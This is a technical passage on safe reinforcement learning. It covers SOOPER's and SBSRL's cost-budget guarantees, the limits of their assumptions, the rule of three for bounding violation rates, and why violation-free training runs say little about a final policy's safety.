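Suppose the budget is 25, the episode's cost so far is 15, and there is no discounting. The model predicts a further cost of 8 after the proposed action, and the uncertainty penalty is 4. The total is 27, which exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the uncertainty penalty might fall to 1, which lowers the total to 24, and SOOPER permits the action. The new policy can therefore take more of its proposed actions as the model improves.

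Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the agent observes the state, that the cautious policy is safe, and that the model's uncertainty bounds always contain the true dynamics. On five simulated tasks without images, they recorded the largest average cost at any point in training, which is more informative than the final cost. This cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks.

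One of the tests of SOOPER used images. In this task, a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a marked part of its track. The policy received three consecutive greyscale images, each 64 by 64 pixels, so that it could infer speed. An encoder trained beforehand in a simulation with different dynamics compressed the images, and SOOPER learned its model from the compressed codes. The average cost stayed within the budget during training, and performance was close to the best possible.

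This is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem requires the codes to behave like a true state, with known limits on the model's error, and nobody has shown this for the encoder. Mootz and colleagues showed with a similar cart that an encoder can discard the cart's position and still allow accurate predictions of everything it keeps.

SOOPER also learned on a physical model car that had to drive around tyres. It achieved roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy while keeping its average cost within the budget. But a motion-capture system measured the car's position, so this test provides no evidence about learning from a camera.

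### Testing a policy in many possible worlds

Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning (SBSRL) replaces the worst-case calculation with a finite set of possible dynamics. It draws M samples from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one of them. If at least one sample is close enough to the real dynamics, the real expected cost is within the original budget. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

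M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−k(B²/2 + φ)))

where k is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real dynamics differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness increases. With B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05, two state variables require 444 samples and four require about 66,000. A latent state with 32 variables, the size that LS3 uses, would require about 10³⁵.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes and kept the average cost within the budget on two simulated tasks. Far fewer samples may therefore be enough in practice. However, the main experiments drew new random dynamics at every step, a shortcut that the theorem does not cover.

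For larger problems, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and state that the guarantee does not cover this version. They tested it on the model car, again with motion capture, in three training runs of 75 episodes each. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres. The published experiments include no task with images.

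Neither SOOPER's theorem nor SBSRL's can guarantee that no violation occurs. If the budget d is zero, SOOPER's condition can never hold, because costs are never negative, so the cautious policy would take every action and the agent would learn nothing new. SBSRL's theorem assumes an initial policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a positive margin, which is impossible when the budget is zero. Both proofs also assume Gaussian disturbances, which are unbounded, so there is always some chance that a disturbance pushes the system into an unsafe state. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave constraints on individual states to future work.

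### What zero observed violations show

Suppose a fixed policy has a probability p of a violation in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The probability of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 episodes without a violation, it gives the bound of about 0.3 per cent from the first section. At that rate, the next 1,000 episodes would contain three violations on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

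Bounding the rate of rare accidents requires far more data. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the required distance, 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurred, the same standard of evidence would require about 435 million miles.

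The calculation assumes that the cars use the same software throughout and that the test roads are representative. After a software update, the earlier miles would no longer be direct evidence about the new version.

During training, the policy changes continually, so the episodes do not share one value of p. They are not independent either, because each update depends on what happened in earlier episodes. A training run without violations therefore limits only the average violation rate of all the policies used, and is weak evidence about the final one. For example, suppose each of 1,000 training episodes uses a new policy. The first 999 policies never cause a violation, but the last causes one in half of its episodes. The whole run then has a 50 per cent chance of being free of violations. If it is, applying the rule of three to the final policy would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent,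 when its true rate is 50 per cent.

A shield that depends on a detector still has this problem. Even if the detector's weights stay fixed, the robot goes to different places as its policy changes, so the detector receives different images. A low rate of missed obstacles early in training may therefore rise later.

Researchers can test the final policy by freezing its weights and running new episodes under the conditions in which the robot will work. They can test safety during training by treating each complete training run as one trial, because runs with independent random seeds follow the same procedure. Hunt and colleagues had at least four runs of VSRL per environment. If four runs have no violations, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of training runs with a violation is still 53 per cent. The case for VSRL's safety therefore rests mainly on its proof and the proof's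 assumptions.

Showing that fewer than 1 per cent of training runs contain a violation would take 299 runs without one. That is hardly practical on a physical robot but feasible in a fast simulator. Tomilin and colleagues completed a 500-million-step PPO run on a simple robot-arm task, without images, in 13 minutes, so 299 such runs would take about 65 hours. Every run would have to avoid violations from the first step, but in the CRAX results without images, every method still had an average cost above zero on every task after training.
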